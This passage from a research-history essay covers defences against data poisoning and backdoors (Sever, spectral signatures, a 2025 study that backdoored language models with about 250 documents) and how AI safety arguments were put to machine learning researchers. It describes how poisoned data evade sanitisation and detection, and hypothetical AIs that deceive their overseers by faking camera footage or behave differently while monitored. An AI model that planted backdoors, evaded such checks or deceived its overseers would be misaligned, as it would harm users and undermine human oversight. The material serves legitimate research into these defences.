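The same three authors went on to test five common ways of removing outliers. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, considered rules that discard a point if it is:

- far from its class centre
- far from that centre along the line between the classes
- far from its nearest neighbours
- outside the main directions in which the data vary
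- badly fitted by a model trained on all the data.

Existing attacks failed against these rules, mostly because the attacks' designers had not considered defences. With 3% poisoned data, attacks designed to evade the rules raised the error of a spam classifier trained on e-mails from the energy company Enron from 3% to 24%, and the error on the film reviews from 12% to 29%.

Koh and colleagues found that an attacker can coordinate poisoned points so that each one looks normal. Pruning had failed in high dimensions for a similar reason. The points also need not have a high loss under the final model, so a defender cannot find them by looking for badly fitted examples. Regularisation limits how strongly any single point can affect a model, but it sometimes made the classifier more vulnerable.

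The attacker in these experiments knew an unusual amount, including the training data, the defender's procedure and the test set. No one inspected the data, though a human reader might have noticed that some of the poisoned e-mails made no sense. The result is still strong evidence against relying on these five rules, because a defender usually cannot know what an attacker has learned.

### Filtering gradients

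Steinhardt and the researchers who developed the filter set out to protect models in general. In *Sever*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) acknowledged that the promise of practical robust estimation in high dimensions was "yet to be realized". Some existing methods relied on convex programs too slow for large datasets, and others assumed a particular distribution and were inaccurate on real data.

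*Sever* applies the filter to gradients instead of data points. A point's gradient is a vector showing how its loss changes with each model parameter, so it determines which way the point pulls the model during training. At the end of ordinary training, these pulls cancel. If outliers have moved the model far from where the inliers alone would have put it, the outliers' gradients must therefore be large and point in a similar direction. By the variance argument, this raises the variance of the gradients in that direction.

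The method has four steps.

1. Train the model in the usual way.
2. Compute the gradient of each training point and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which the gradients vary most, and score each point by its squared component in that direction.
4. Remove points with high scores and train again, until the variance is low enough.

If the inliers' gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, then with probability at least 9 in 10 the procedure ends at parameters where the average gradient over clean data is at most of order σ√ε, plus a small term for imperfect training. This bound does not depend on the number of parameters. For a convex loss, the model is then close to the best one, but a neural network may only have reached parameters where small changes bring little improvement.

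The experiments used a simpler version that removes a fixed share of points in each round for a fixed number of rounds. On the Enron e-mails with 1% poison, the worst attack raised its error to 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the alternatives and 3% without poison. In a regression problem from drug design with 10% outliers, its mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 on clean data.

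With 3% poison, *Sever* also failed to stop an attack that raised the spam error to 13.5%. The error stayed below about 7% for 42 of the 48 attacks at this level. In the other six, the first two rounds missed some outliers because the model classified them correctly and they had no gradient. *Sever* could detect them only after removing other outliers. A third round reduced the error to at most 7.4% in all six cases.

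These tests were harder than those of the 2017 filter, because Diakonikolas and colleagues generated the poisoned data with the algorithm that had broken the five earlier defences and searched for the settings that hurt *Sever* most. But that algorithm was designed against other defences, and no attacker responded to the third round. The theorem could not guarantee that *Sever* would withstand a new attack on the drug data, because for linear regression it requires on the order of d⁵/ε² samples. With 410 measurements, that is about 10¹⁵ samples, and the training set had 3,084.

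### Spectral signatures of backdoors

The attacks described so far aim to raise the overall error. A backdoor doesn't change ordinary performance, so a defender can't detect it by measuring average accuracy. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) used robust statistics to look for the poisoned data directly. Jerry Li had also helped develop the filter.

Their test case was CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. The attacker takes images of one kind of object, such as aeroplanes, adds a small mark and labels them as birds. With 250 or 500 such images, the trained network usually classified around 90% or more of marked aeroplanes as birds, while its accuracy on normal images stayed at 92 to 93%.

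Poisoned images hardly stand out in their pixels, because natural photographs vary so much, but they do stand out in the network's learned representation, the list of numbers that a later layer computes for each image. Training amplifies the mark there because it is a strong clue to the label. The defence collects the representations of all images with a given label, finds the direction in which they vary most, removes the images that lie farthest out along it, and trains a new network on the rest. The defender must supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the method removes 1.5 times that many.

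This often removed every poisoned image. In one of the worst cases, 57 of 250 remained, but the trigger caused the retrained network to misclassify images only 2% of the time, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poison. The method also worked after Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single, more varied class.

A lemma gives conditions under which the method should work. If the clean and poisoned representations each have variance at most σ² in every direction, and their means are at least σ√(6/ε) apart, then removing the most extreme points eliminates nearly all the poison. For ε = 5%, the required distance is about 11σ. The lemma doesn't guarantee that a trained network will separate the two groups this far, and an attacker has a strong incentive to prevent it.

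Later attacks did so. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes tests on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, in which the defence could flag 135. For most pairs of classes it flagged no poisoned images, and at best it flagged about half, even though the experimenters had specified which class to examine.

One remedy, used in the later defence SPECTRE, is to estimate the clean data's covariance robustly and rescale the representations so that clean data would have variance 1 in every direction. Directions in which clean images naturally vary a lot then no longer make the poison harder to detect. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) proves that the robust estimate is essential in at least some cases. Rescaling by the ordinary covariance gives every direction a variance of 1, including the poisoned one, which hides the poison. The filter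 then removes points along an essentially random direction, and the share of poison does not fall.

SPECTRE was not reliable either. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), it detected the poison from a new attack in some cases, such as on a dataset of house numbers, but could not separate poisoned from clean examples on CIFAR-10. Researchers have still kept adapting the idea. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models that process computer code, where every attack tested succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

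### A near-constant number of documents

Most studies of poisoned language models assumed that the attacker controls a percentage of the training text. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a percentage is the wrong measure. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The other half, all from the two smallest sizes, received half or double that amount. Among the models that followed the rule, the largest received over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

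The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. A rise of 50 already means noticeably garbled output, and by the end of training the rise exceeded 200 in every model poisoned with 250 or 500 documents. The backdoor also became effective at a similar stage of training in each case.

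The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. The table compares 250 of them with the 0.1% of the training data that an earlier study let its attacker control.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
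| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The pattern also held for a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German, and for fine-tuning, the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In the fine-tuning experiments, a trigger made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

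Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic safety training, so they did not show that an attacker could compromise a finished product this way. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The backdoors triggered simple behaviours, and more complex ones may need more poisoned data. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so applying the result to much larger models is an extrapolation.

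### What this means for guarantees about a fraction

Formally, a guarantee for a contamination fraction of 1% covers this attack. A corpus of 260 billion tokens holds about 155 million documents of that length, so 1% is about 1.5 million documents, and the attack needs only 250. But the guarantees do not limit the harm a backdoor does. At a fraction of 0.00016%, the bound for *Sever* limits the poison's effect on the average gradient to about 0.0013σ, up to a constant. A backdoor can still work within that limit, because the average is over ordinary text, where the trigger almost never occurs. Tran and his co-authors had run into the same problem in 2018, when they found that methods for robust training, a family that includes *Sever*, did not reliably detect backdoored images.

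Detection guarantees do address the right harm, but they weaken as the poisoned fraction falls. At 0.00016%, the separation required by the spectral-signature lemma rises from 11σ to about 1,900σ. The lemma's finite-sample version also requires more poisoned points than the representation has dimensions. Language models' representations typically have thousands of dimensions, so this version doesn't cover 250 poisoned documents. The method might still find them, but the lemma gives no reason to expect it to.

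In mean estimation, adding clean points lowers ε and improves the guarantee. But when a backdoor needs a nearly fixed number of poisoned documents, adding clean text does little to stop the attack and makes the poisoned documents harder to find.

Some later defences instead guarantee that a prediction will withstand a certain number of poisoned examples. Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2021, divides the training data into k separate parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. Adding or removing one example affects only one part, so it changes at most one vote and narrows the winner's lead by at most two. If 150 classifiers vote for "cat" and 79 for "dog", the attacker must add or remove at least 36 examples to erase the lead of 71. The guarantee needs no assumption about the clean data, but it covers one prediction at a time, whereas the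 2016 theorems concern a whole distribution.

The method certifies correct answers for more than 46% of CIFAR-10 test images against 10 poisoned examples and about 34% against 20, according to Wang, Levine and Feizi's *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022). Their version lets the classifiers' training sets overlap in a controlled way and raises such figures by up to 3.9 percentage points.

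These numbers of poisoned examples are small, and the approach would be expensive for language models. Protecting a single choice between two words against 250 poisoned documents requires a lead of 500 votes, and so at least 500 separately trained models. If the 260 billion tokens were split evenly among 500 models, each would train on about 520 million, less than a twentieth of what the smallest model in the table was trained on.

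### Research use and deployed systems

Applied researchers used the 2016 ideas against spam poisoning and backdoors, compared new attacks with the resulting defences, and extended those defences to code and to federated learning, in which many devices train a model together. There is much less evidence about deployed systems. The successes of *Sever*, spectral signatures and vote-based certificates all come from research datasets, and none of the papers on these methods reports a company using them in production.

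That does not prove neglect, because a company may prefer not to publish its defences. But cost alone would make some of the methods unattractive. *Sever* retrains the model after each round of removal, which takes little time for a spam classifier but would multiply the largest expense in building a language model. It also needs a gradient for every training example, and for a model with 13 billion parameters each gradient has 13 billion entries.

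The 2025 study suggests that the problem is still open for language models. Souly and her co-authors mention filtering the data before training and searching the finished model for backdoors only as directions for future work. They do see one advantage for defenders, who can inspect both the data and the model after the attacker has chosen the poison.

### The dispute over realistic adversaries

Some machine learning researchers questioned whether the adversaries in such work were worth defending against. They mainly criticised research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs to make a trained model err. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that researchers working on defences had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. Four of the five authors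 worked at Google Brain, so doubts about worst-case adversaries also arose outside debates about alignment.

In the standard game, the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only within a small mathematical distance. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers that used these rules but found no real system whose attackers had to follow them. The usual example was a stop sign altered almost invisibly to fool a self-driving car. An attacker could more easily knock the sign over or put a bag on it, and a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

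They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. A model with a 1% error rate fails after about a hundred tries on average. Many defences against small changes increased the error rate on unmodified images, which made this attack easier. The best defence for handwritten digits at the time withstood small changes, but its accuracy fell to zero when they altered only the background and left the digits readable.

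In the paper itself, Ian Goodfellow, one of the five, disagreed with part of the argument. He thought a standard test set could also be a poor guide to the conditions a deployed model would face, and that research on small changes could be useful basic science. He thought designers should estimate how often attacks will occur, since it is too pessimistic to assume an attacker is always present and too optimistic to assume there never is one. In one comparison, a defended model was worth its loss of ordinary accuracy only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of cases. This mix of ordinary and attacked cases resembles Huber's mixture of a known distribution and an adversary's contribution, but it applies to the inputs a model receives after training.

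Goodfellow also helped write a broader defence of the field, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), with Carlini, Athalye and colleagues. They conceded that the standard game is highly limited and does not match real threats, but thought it a useful exercise because a model that fails against small changes would almost certainly fail against realistic attackers. They also gave reasons to study adversaries even when nobody is attacking. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while a deliberate search may succeed. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) adds that worst-case behaviour will matter more as people use machine learning where more is at stake.

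Another response was to remove the artificial limits. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image that human judges unanimously recognised as a bird or a bicycle. The model could decline to answer, but a single confident mistake would defeat it. To qualify, it had to answer correctly on at least 80% of a set of ordinary images. The first model to survive for 90 days would win a large prize. The group, which included Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, wanted models that never make confident mistakes, partly because such a guarantee would also prevent accidents.

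Researchers later gave the same justifications for work on language models. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) distinguishes defending against real attackers from learning how a system behaves in the worst case, and *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) repeats both reasons. In practice, researchers usually estimate the worst case with the strongest attack they can find, so a failed attack is only weak evidence of robustness because a better one may exist.

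Gilmer and his co-authors explicitly excluded from their complaint the broader literature that treats estimation as a game against an adversary, which includes robust statistics. They mentioned training-set poisoning as a separate problem. Poisoning also fits their demand for a realistic threat better than the altered stop sign does. Souly and her co-authors cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of one common training dataset. That 0.27% is more than a thousand times the share that was enough to backdoor the 13-billion-parameter model. The poisoning game of 2017 is less realistic in one respect, because few real attackers can see all the clean data before choosing the poison.

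## How the same authors presented AI risk to machine learning researchers

Unlike spam, the dangers that most worried Steinhardt and Christiano lay in the future, and in 2016 many AI researchers did not want to discuss them. Andrew Ng of Baidu, a Chinese search company, had compared worrying about long-term AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute, describes that summer's four White House symposia on AI, where speakers often insisted on talking only about short-term issues. But when they discussed their own research, many raised questions of control, transparency and bias, which also matter for advanced systems.

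Steinhardt, Christiano and their co-authors approached this audience through the faults of systems that already existed.

### Steinhardt's essay of 2015

In June 2015, while a doctoral student, Steinhardt wrote *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, an essay for other researchers. In it he asked whether AI deserves as much care as a bridge, or more.

He expected little disagreement about ordinary engineering. Trained models are opaque, hard to divide into parts that engineers can check separately, and fragile when conditions change. He cited a program for recognising names in text that was 92% accurate on one dataset and 58% accurate on another that looked similar. Researchers knew of very few practical conditions under which a model trained in one situation would work in another.

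His case for extra precautions was more tentative. He considered only risks that could affect a large fraction of the world's population: cyber-attacks, autonomous weapons, sudden mass unemployment, systems too opaque for people to control, and a very capable AI that pursues too narrow a goal. He thought each was unlikely but not implausible, and pointed out that the total risk could still be large. For example, five independent risks of 3% each would mean a 14% chance of at least one catastrophe.

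He also explained why AI might be harder to control than a bridge. A bridge has few tasks, mainly to stay standing, and engineers can check measurable properties such as tensile strength. An AI system might have to do almost anything, and its abilities might change too quickly for trial and error. He added, as he later told Imbue, that observation corrects a system's knowledge more readily than its values.

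One project he proposed was close to his later work on robust statistics. People's actions don't reliably show what they value, so he wanted methods that provably recover hidden quantities from indirect evidence, under well-understood assumptions. He did not yet assume that an adversary could choose the errors in that evidence.

Some readers would object that it was too early to worry. Steinhardt found this reasonable in the abstract, but he thought researchers already understood some of the risks and that work on them would often also make existing systems more useful.

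### Five problems and a cleaning robot

A year later, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues kept the engineering problems but left out most of the catastrophes. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and illustrated five kinds with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

| Problem | What the robot might do | What went wrong |
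|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | knock over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean | the objective ignores other things people care about |
| Reward hacking | switch off its vision so that it finds no mess | the objective has a loophole |
| Scalable oversight | throw away someone's phone | people cannot answer a question about every object |
| Safe exploration | put a wet mop in an electrical outlet | the robot has to learn by trying things |
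| Distributional shift | use harsh factory chemicals in an office | conditions differ from those in training |

For each problem, they considered possible solutions and proposed experiments. To prevent side effects, a designer might penalise the robot for changing its surroundings, but the robot would then try to stop everyone else from changing anything. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stayed passive. The designer would then have to define passivity, which can't simply mean stopping, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is dangerous.

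Another idea was to limit the robot's influence, as measured by its empowerment. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that the robot's future actions can share with the future state of its surroundings. It captures precise control better than impact. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not. Penalizing empowerment might even lead the robot to break a vase now to remove the option of breaking it later.

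The discussion of distributional shift is closer to the theorems of robust statistics. A common approach assumes that the inputs may change while the relation between inputs and outputs stays the same. Nobody can test this assumption, so a system that relies on it may fail without warning. Amodei and colleagues were interested in models that specify less. In linear regression, for instance, suppose that

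y = ⟨w\*, x⟩ + v, where the noise v averages zero for every x.

This is enough to identify w\*, whatever the shape of the noise, and w\* still gives the best predictions if the distribution of x changes. The guarantee does not cover contamination, because an adversary who corrupts even a small share of the outcomes can make the average noise differ from zero.

They also borrowed the idea of a contract from software engineering, which specifies how a component will behave under stated conditions. Most machine learning systems have only a brittle, implicit contract that they will work if the test data have the same distribution as the training data. This condition rarely holds in practice and is difficult to check.

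### What they left out

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had made famous the kind of accident in which a machine far more intelligent than people pursues a badly specified goal. Amodei and colleagues cited the book but thought people could discuss accidents productively without such extreme scenarios, and that invoking them could lead to imprecise speculation. They expected the same basic problems to become more important as AI improved. They said little about large accidents except that the risk is hard to gauge.

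*Concrete Problems* also mostly leaves out adversaries. Near the end it lists related problems it does not cover, including privacy, fairness and security, which concerns what a malicious adversary can do to a system. The first work it cites under security is the crowdsourcing paper that Steinhardt had written with Valiant and Charikar that same month. So Steinhardt was working on worst-case guarantees and on accidents at the same time, but *Concrete Problems* treats them as separate subjects.

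The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with very advanced AI, made a different choice in its own machine learning agenda that year. The agenda sought guarantees that "may seem extreme" in ordinary applications, such as a guarantee that a system will make no significant mistakes after a certain period (Taylor 2016). Solutions also had to keep working as systems became much more capable, which ruled out methods that depended on the system never discovering some fact or thinking of some strategy. Amodei and colleagues described MIRI's work as more philosophical than theirs and noted that it had not focused much on modern machine learning.

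For Amodei at least, this was a view about how to do research as well as a way to reach an audience. In the conversation that Conn published, Amodei told the interviewer, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, that extreme scenarios might eventually arise and that he was glad someone was thinking about them. He called his disagreement with the AI safety community tactical. He wanted to propose a problem, test whether a real system had it, and revise the idea, because science had gained so much from that cycle.

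### How researchers and the press received it

Google announced the paper in a research blog post, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, in which Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and proposed to ground it in real machine learning research. Two months later, Amodei said the reaction had been better than he expected. He said most news stories had described serious engineers working out what could go wrong. He added that AI researchers liked having problems they could write papers about, and that people worried about long-term risk recognised some of their own concerns in the paper's list of problems.

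Amodei quoted Oren Etzioni, who directed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, as saying of the paper's authors, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Yet Etzioni also told GeekWire in 2016 that the existential risk from AI was "just way overblown" and that an asteroid was much more likely to destroy life on Earth. Amodei thought doubts like Etzioni's arose largely because the long-term problem was so vague that it was unclear how anyone could work on it. But a researcher could support work on side effects and reward hacking and still believe that AI would never threaten humanity.

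Describing the reception of his own paper, Amodei said he had never met anyone who thought that nobody should work on these problems. Some researchers he met thought it was someone else's job, which he did not mind as long as enough others took an interest. But people who disliked the paper had little reason to tell him so.

Other evidence supports part of his account. A White House report in October 2016 discussed the paper's open problems, according to MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). But the press did not always keep to the sober framing. eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems* (2016) introduced the paper by mentioning DeepMind's recent work on a "kill switch for rogue AI systems".

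Five years later, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* a landmark and used its five problems to organise a summary of AI safety. The 2021 paper defines the field as the study of long-term risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Amodei and colleagues had tried to make their argument without relying on AGI, but some readers still classed their paper as work on AGI risk.

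### Adversaries return in 2021

Steinhardt and Schulman made a second attempt with Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Nicholas Carlini of Google. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) divided the field into four areas. Robustness means withstanding attacks and rare events, monitoring means detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour, and alignment concerns objectives that are hard to specify. External safety uses machine learning to reduce dangers around AI systems, such as cyber-attacks.

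Hendrycks and his co-authors now treated adversaries as central. They wanted defences against a broader range of attacks, including ones that visibly change the input and ones the defender has not seen before. Like Gilmer and colleagues, they warned against concentrating on the simplified game in which an attacker may alter an image only slightly.

They also gave a reason to study adversaries even when there is no human attacker. Suppose one neural network has learned to score how good an outcome is, and another chooses actions to maximise that score. The second will tend to find any errors in the scoring, just as an attacker finds inputs that fool a classifier. If one output in a million has a wildly inflated score, random tests will rarely reveal it, but an agent that picks the highest-scoring of ten million outputs will almost certainly pick one with an inflated score. The scoring network's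 average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform in this role.

*Concrete Problems* had treated reward hacking as a kind of accident and kept accidents separate from adversarial robustness. In 2021, Hendrycks and his co-authors connected the two by treating reward hacking as a problem of adversarial robustness. They hoped that systems able to withstand environments chosen by an adversary would also cope better with unusual conditions that arise by chance.

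They discussed deception in similarly ordinary terms. Their examples were an experiment in which simple digital organisms evolved to "play dead" while they were being monitored and behave differently afterwards, and the cars Volkswagen built to evade emissions tests. The paper suggests that an advanced AI could come to deceive its overseers without malice, because deception earned it more human approval.

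### Interesting problems instead of philosophy

Hendrycks explained the strategy behind the paper to readers of a newsletter about alignment. He wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety, far more than the existing community of specialists. He expected research only about AGI to attract too few of them, since it was "a nonstarter" for most academics and many industry researchers. He planned to offer interesting problems and make safety work prestigious rather than "try to win over the community with alignment philosophy arguments".

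He and his co-authors therefore avoided the term AGI. They either left existential risk (human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster) implicit or used the phrase "permanent catastrophe". Hendrycks said he would have enjoyed discussing at length how detecting anomalies could help against engineered pathogens and deceptive AI. A later guide to the same problems does discuss existential risk, and in it he explained that much of the academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of that risk.

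He also thought his fellow alignment researchers should stop sneering at work that was useful in both the short and the long term, such as research on adversaries, and should welcome able researchers who had no connection to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement many alignment researchers belonged to. He said some of the resistance to work on adversarial robustness came from within AI safety.

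Under this strategy, a researcher who took up anomaly detection because of the paper might never learn why its authors considered the problem urgent, and might choose a version that mattered little for advanced AI. The strategy also makes the paper's reception hard to interpret, because researchers could be interested in the problems without agreeing with the argument that the authors had deliberately left out.

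### Engineering and Philosophy

In 2022 Steinhardt addressed the disagreement more directly, in a series of essays for machine learning researchers. He described two ways of thinking about future risks, which he called engineering and philosophy. People who take the engineering approach start from the failures of past and present systems and ask which of them will get worse. Those who take the philosophy approach consider the limit of very advanced systems, and accept thought experiments that would be implausible with current technology, such as Bostrom's AI that maximises the number of paperclips.

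Engineers and philosophers agree on some conclusions for different reasons. Both worry about misaligned objectives, engineers because they have seen what a social network's recommender system does and philosophers because of conceptual arguments. They disagree more about robustness. Philosophers may expect a self-driving car's mistakes to disappear with more training data, and worry instead about situations where people could not provide the right data even in principle.

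Steinhardt said he had started out mostly on the Engineering side, though with more sympathy for Philosophy than the median machine learning researcher, whose sympathy he put at about 0%. In a reply to a reader, he described the field's default as 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy. He put himself at 70–30 and recommended something nearer to 50–50. These figures are the impressions of one insider who had been in the field since 2011, and he offered no survey to support them.

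Steinhardt had moved towards Philosophy because he saw larger scale repeatedly produce new kinds of behaviour in machine learning. Cheap storage made learning from data practical around 1995, and faster hardware did the same for deep neural networks around 2015. In 2020 a large language model could perform new tasks after seeing a few examples. The following year, researchers found networks that failed almost completely on new problems after 1,000 steps of training but solved nearly all of them after a million. Steinhardt argued that someone who predicts the future by extending trends should also extend the trend of surprises, and so should expect failures that no current system shows.

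Steinhardt admitted that his list of surprises probably suffered from selection bias. A reader objected that all his evidence came from the Engineering side, and that he had not shown Philosophy to be any better at predicting such changes. He replied that each approach had strengths. He mainly disagreed with Philosophy because he expected well-chosen experiments on current systems to reveal a lot about future ones.

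Both philosophers and engineers reason about worst cases. The theorists who developed the filter imagined an opponent nobody had met, as a philosopher might, but they defined exactly what it could do and then proved a bound. An engineer does something similar when designing a bridge for the heaviest load it could carry. If Steinhardt was right about the low sympathy for Philosophy, it could therefore reflect a dislike of imaginary machines, of arguments without data or of adversarial assumptions.

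### What researchers told surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences about the future several times since 2016. A separate survey in 2022 covered natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language.

| Survey | Respondents | Response | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI is extremely bad, such as extinction | median 5% |
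| NLP survey, 2022 | 480 | about 5% of the field's active authors | whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% agreed |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | median 5% |

The median estimate of 5% suggests that most researchers do not dismiss existential risk. In the 2023 survey, 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. About 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more, up from about half in 2016.

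The exact percentages are not very reliable. In 2023, some respondents were asked specifically about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%, twice the median for AI causing such an outcome in any way, even though the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. Mentioning loss of control apparently made the outcome easier to imagine.

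Low response rates are a bigger problem. Suppose 85% of the people invited did not reply, and 38% of those who did gave at least a 10% chance. The share among everyone invited could then be anywhere from 6%, if all the others would have given lower numbers, to 91%, if they would all have given at least 10%. That range is too wide to be useful, and narrowing it requires assuming that the people who did not reply roughly resemble those who did. In both this survey and the NLP survey, researchers with strong opinions about AI risk may have been more likely to answer.

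Interviews can show how people reason. In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI researchers and asked for their reactions to specific arguments, such as that a highly intelligent system would fail to pursue exactly what its designers intended, or would try to avoid being switched off. An interviewer can clear up misunderstandings that a questionnaire would miss. But people may be more agreeable in conversation than when reviewing a paper.

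*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 experts to find the beliefs behind the disagreement. Of these experts, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as self-preservation. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such concepts.

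This does not show that explaining the concepts would persuade anyone, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Some researchers did change their minds. In 2025, between leaving Google and joining the AI company Anthropic, Carlini wrote *machines of ruthless efficiency*, an essay addressed to himself as he was five years earlier, arguing that people should have some concern about the future. At that earlier time he was about to co-write *Unsolved Problems*, so he was willing to work on safety problems before the larger argument convinced him.

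### Doubts about extinction and doubts about the worst case

None of these survey questions is about whether researchers should assume an adversary, or whether they prefer a guarantee to a good average score. In the closest one, AI Impacts presented the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that if a system optimises an objective covering only some of the things people care about, it will often push the others to extreme values. This is a more general form of the side-effects problem in *Concrete Problems*.

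In 2016, 39% of respondents called the problem Russell describes very important or among the most important in the field. By 2023, 54% did, and a majority also thought it harder than other problems in AI. Respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now, however. Amodei had met a similar attitude in 2016 among researchers who accepted a problem but left it to others. This response is evidence about priorities, since someone could accept Russell's argument but prefer to study the problem by experiment.

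Amodei took extreme scenarios seriously but wanted problems he could test on real systems. A theorist, on the other hand, could use the contamination model for years without any opinion about extinction. A survey of whether researchers worry about AI therefore does not show whether they would welcome worst-case methods.

Gilmer and colleagues made the clearest objections to adversarial assumptions of any machine learning researchers in this period, and their argument did not involve extinction.

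## Worst-case reasoning at the Alignment Research Center

After founding ARC in 2021, Christiano studied the worst kind of AI that training might produce. This worst case involves no attacker, whereas Gilmer and colleagues had complained about attackers nobody could find in the real world. Christiano described his approach in a blog post that year, and ARC's first report applied it to one problem in detail.

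### A search for failure stories

In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most ideas for preventing this depend on facts that nobody knows yet, such as what neural networks learn, how they behave in new situations and how both change as networks grow. Christiano thought it should be possible to prevent this whatever those facts turn out to be, so he looked for a training algorithm that costs little more than the unsafe alternatives and for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in egregious misalignment.

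Christiano alternates between proposing an algorithm and looking for a story in which it fails. One plausible story is enough to reject an algorithm. If he cannot find one, he makes the algorithm more specific, which makes it easier to attack. An algorithm that survives this is ready for experiments. If a story looks doubtful, he adds detail until it either holds together or contradicts something he knows about the world. If every algorithm fails, he tries to combine the stories into an argument that alignment is impossible in the worst case, which he would also count as a success.

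His first example was human feedback. Suppose an AI predicts what its cameras would show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan with the best rating. If the AI understands the world better than the raters, it may find a plan that takes control of the cameras without any rater noticing and shows false footage that the raters like. Christiano did not know whether or when this would happen, but it was consistent with everything he knew, so he concluded that human feedback alone could not handle the worst case.

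Some stories turn out to be impossible. He tested a more elaborate proposal by imagining an AI that predicts everything by simulating atoms, but the computer running the simulation would be part of the world it had to simulate. However, an AI whose concepts are merely unfamiliar to people causes the same difficulty for the proposal, so he went back to changing the algorithm.

Christiano expected the higher standard to save time in some ways, because it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. He could also work with simple, extreme cases, since a worst-case algorithm has to handle those too. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave another reason for the standard. They feared that a method that works for AI of roughly human ability might fail soon after AI passed that level, leaving too little time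 to develop a new one.

Christiano cited early cryptography as a precedent. Before the field had formal definitions, cryptographers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret. These stories gradually became definitions such as semantic security, which requires that seeing an encrypted message does not help an eavesdropper efficiently work out anything about its content. Christiano conceded that most theorists leave this informal stage quickly. By a worst case, they usually mean something like a particular graph on which an algorithm runs slowly, which they can specify completely, while nobody can completely specify a story about the world. He expected this difference to make it much harder to win over traditional theorists.

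### The vault and the two reporters

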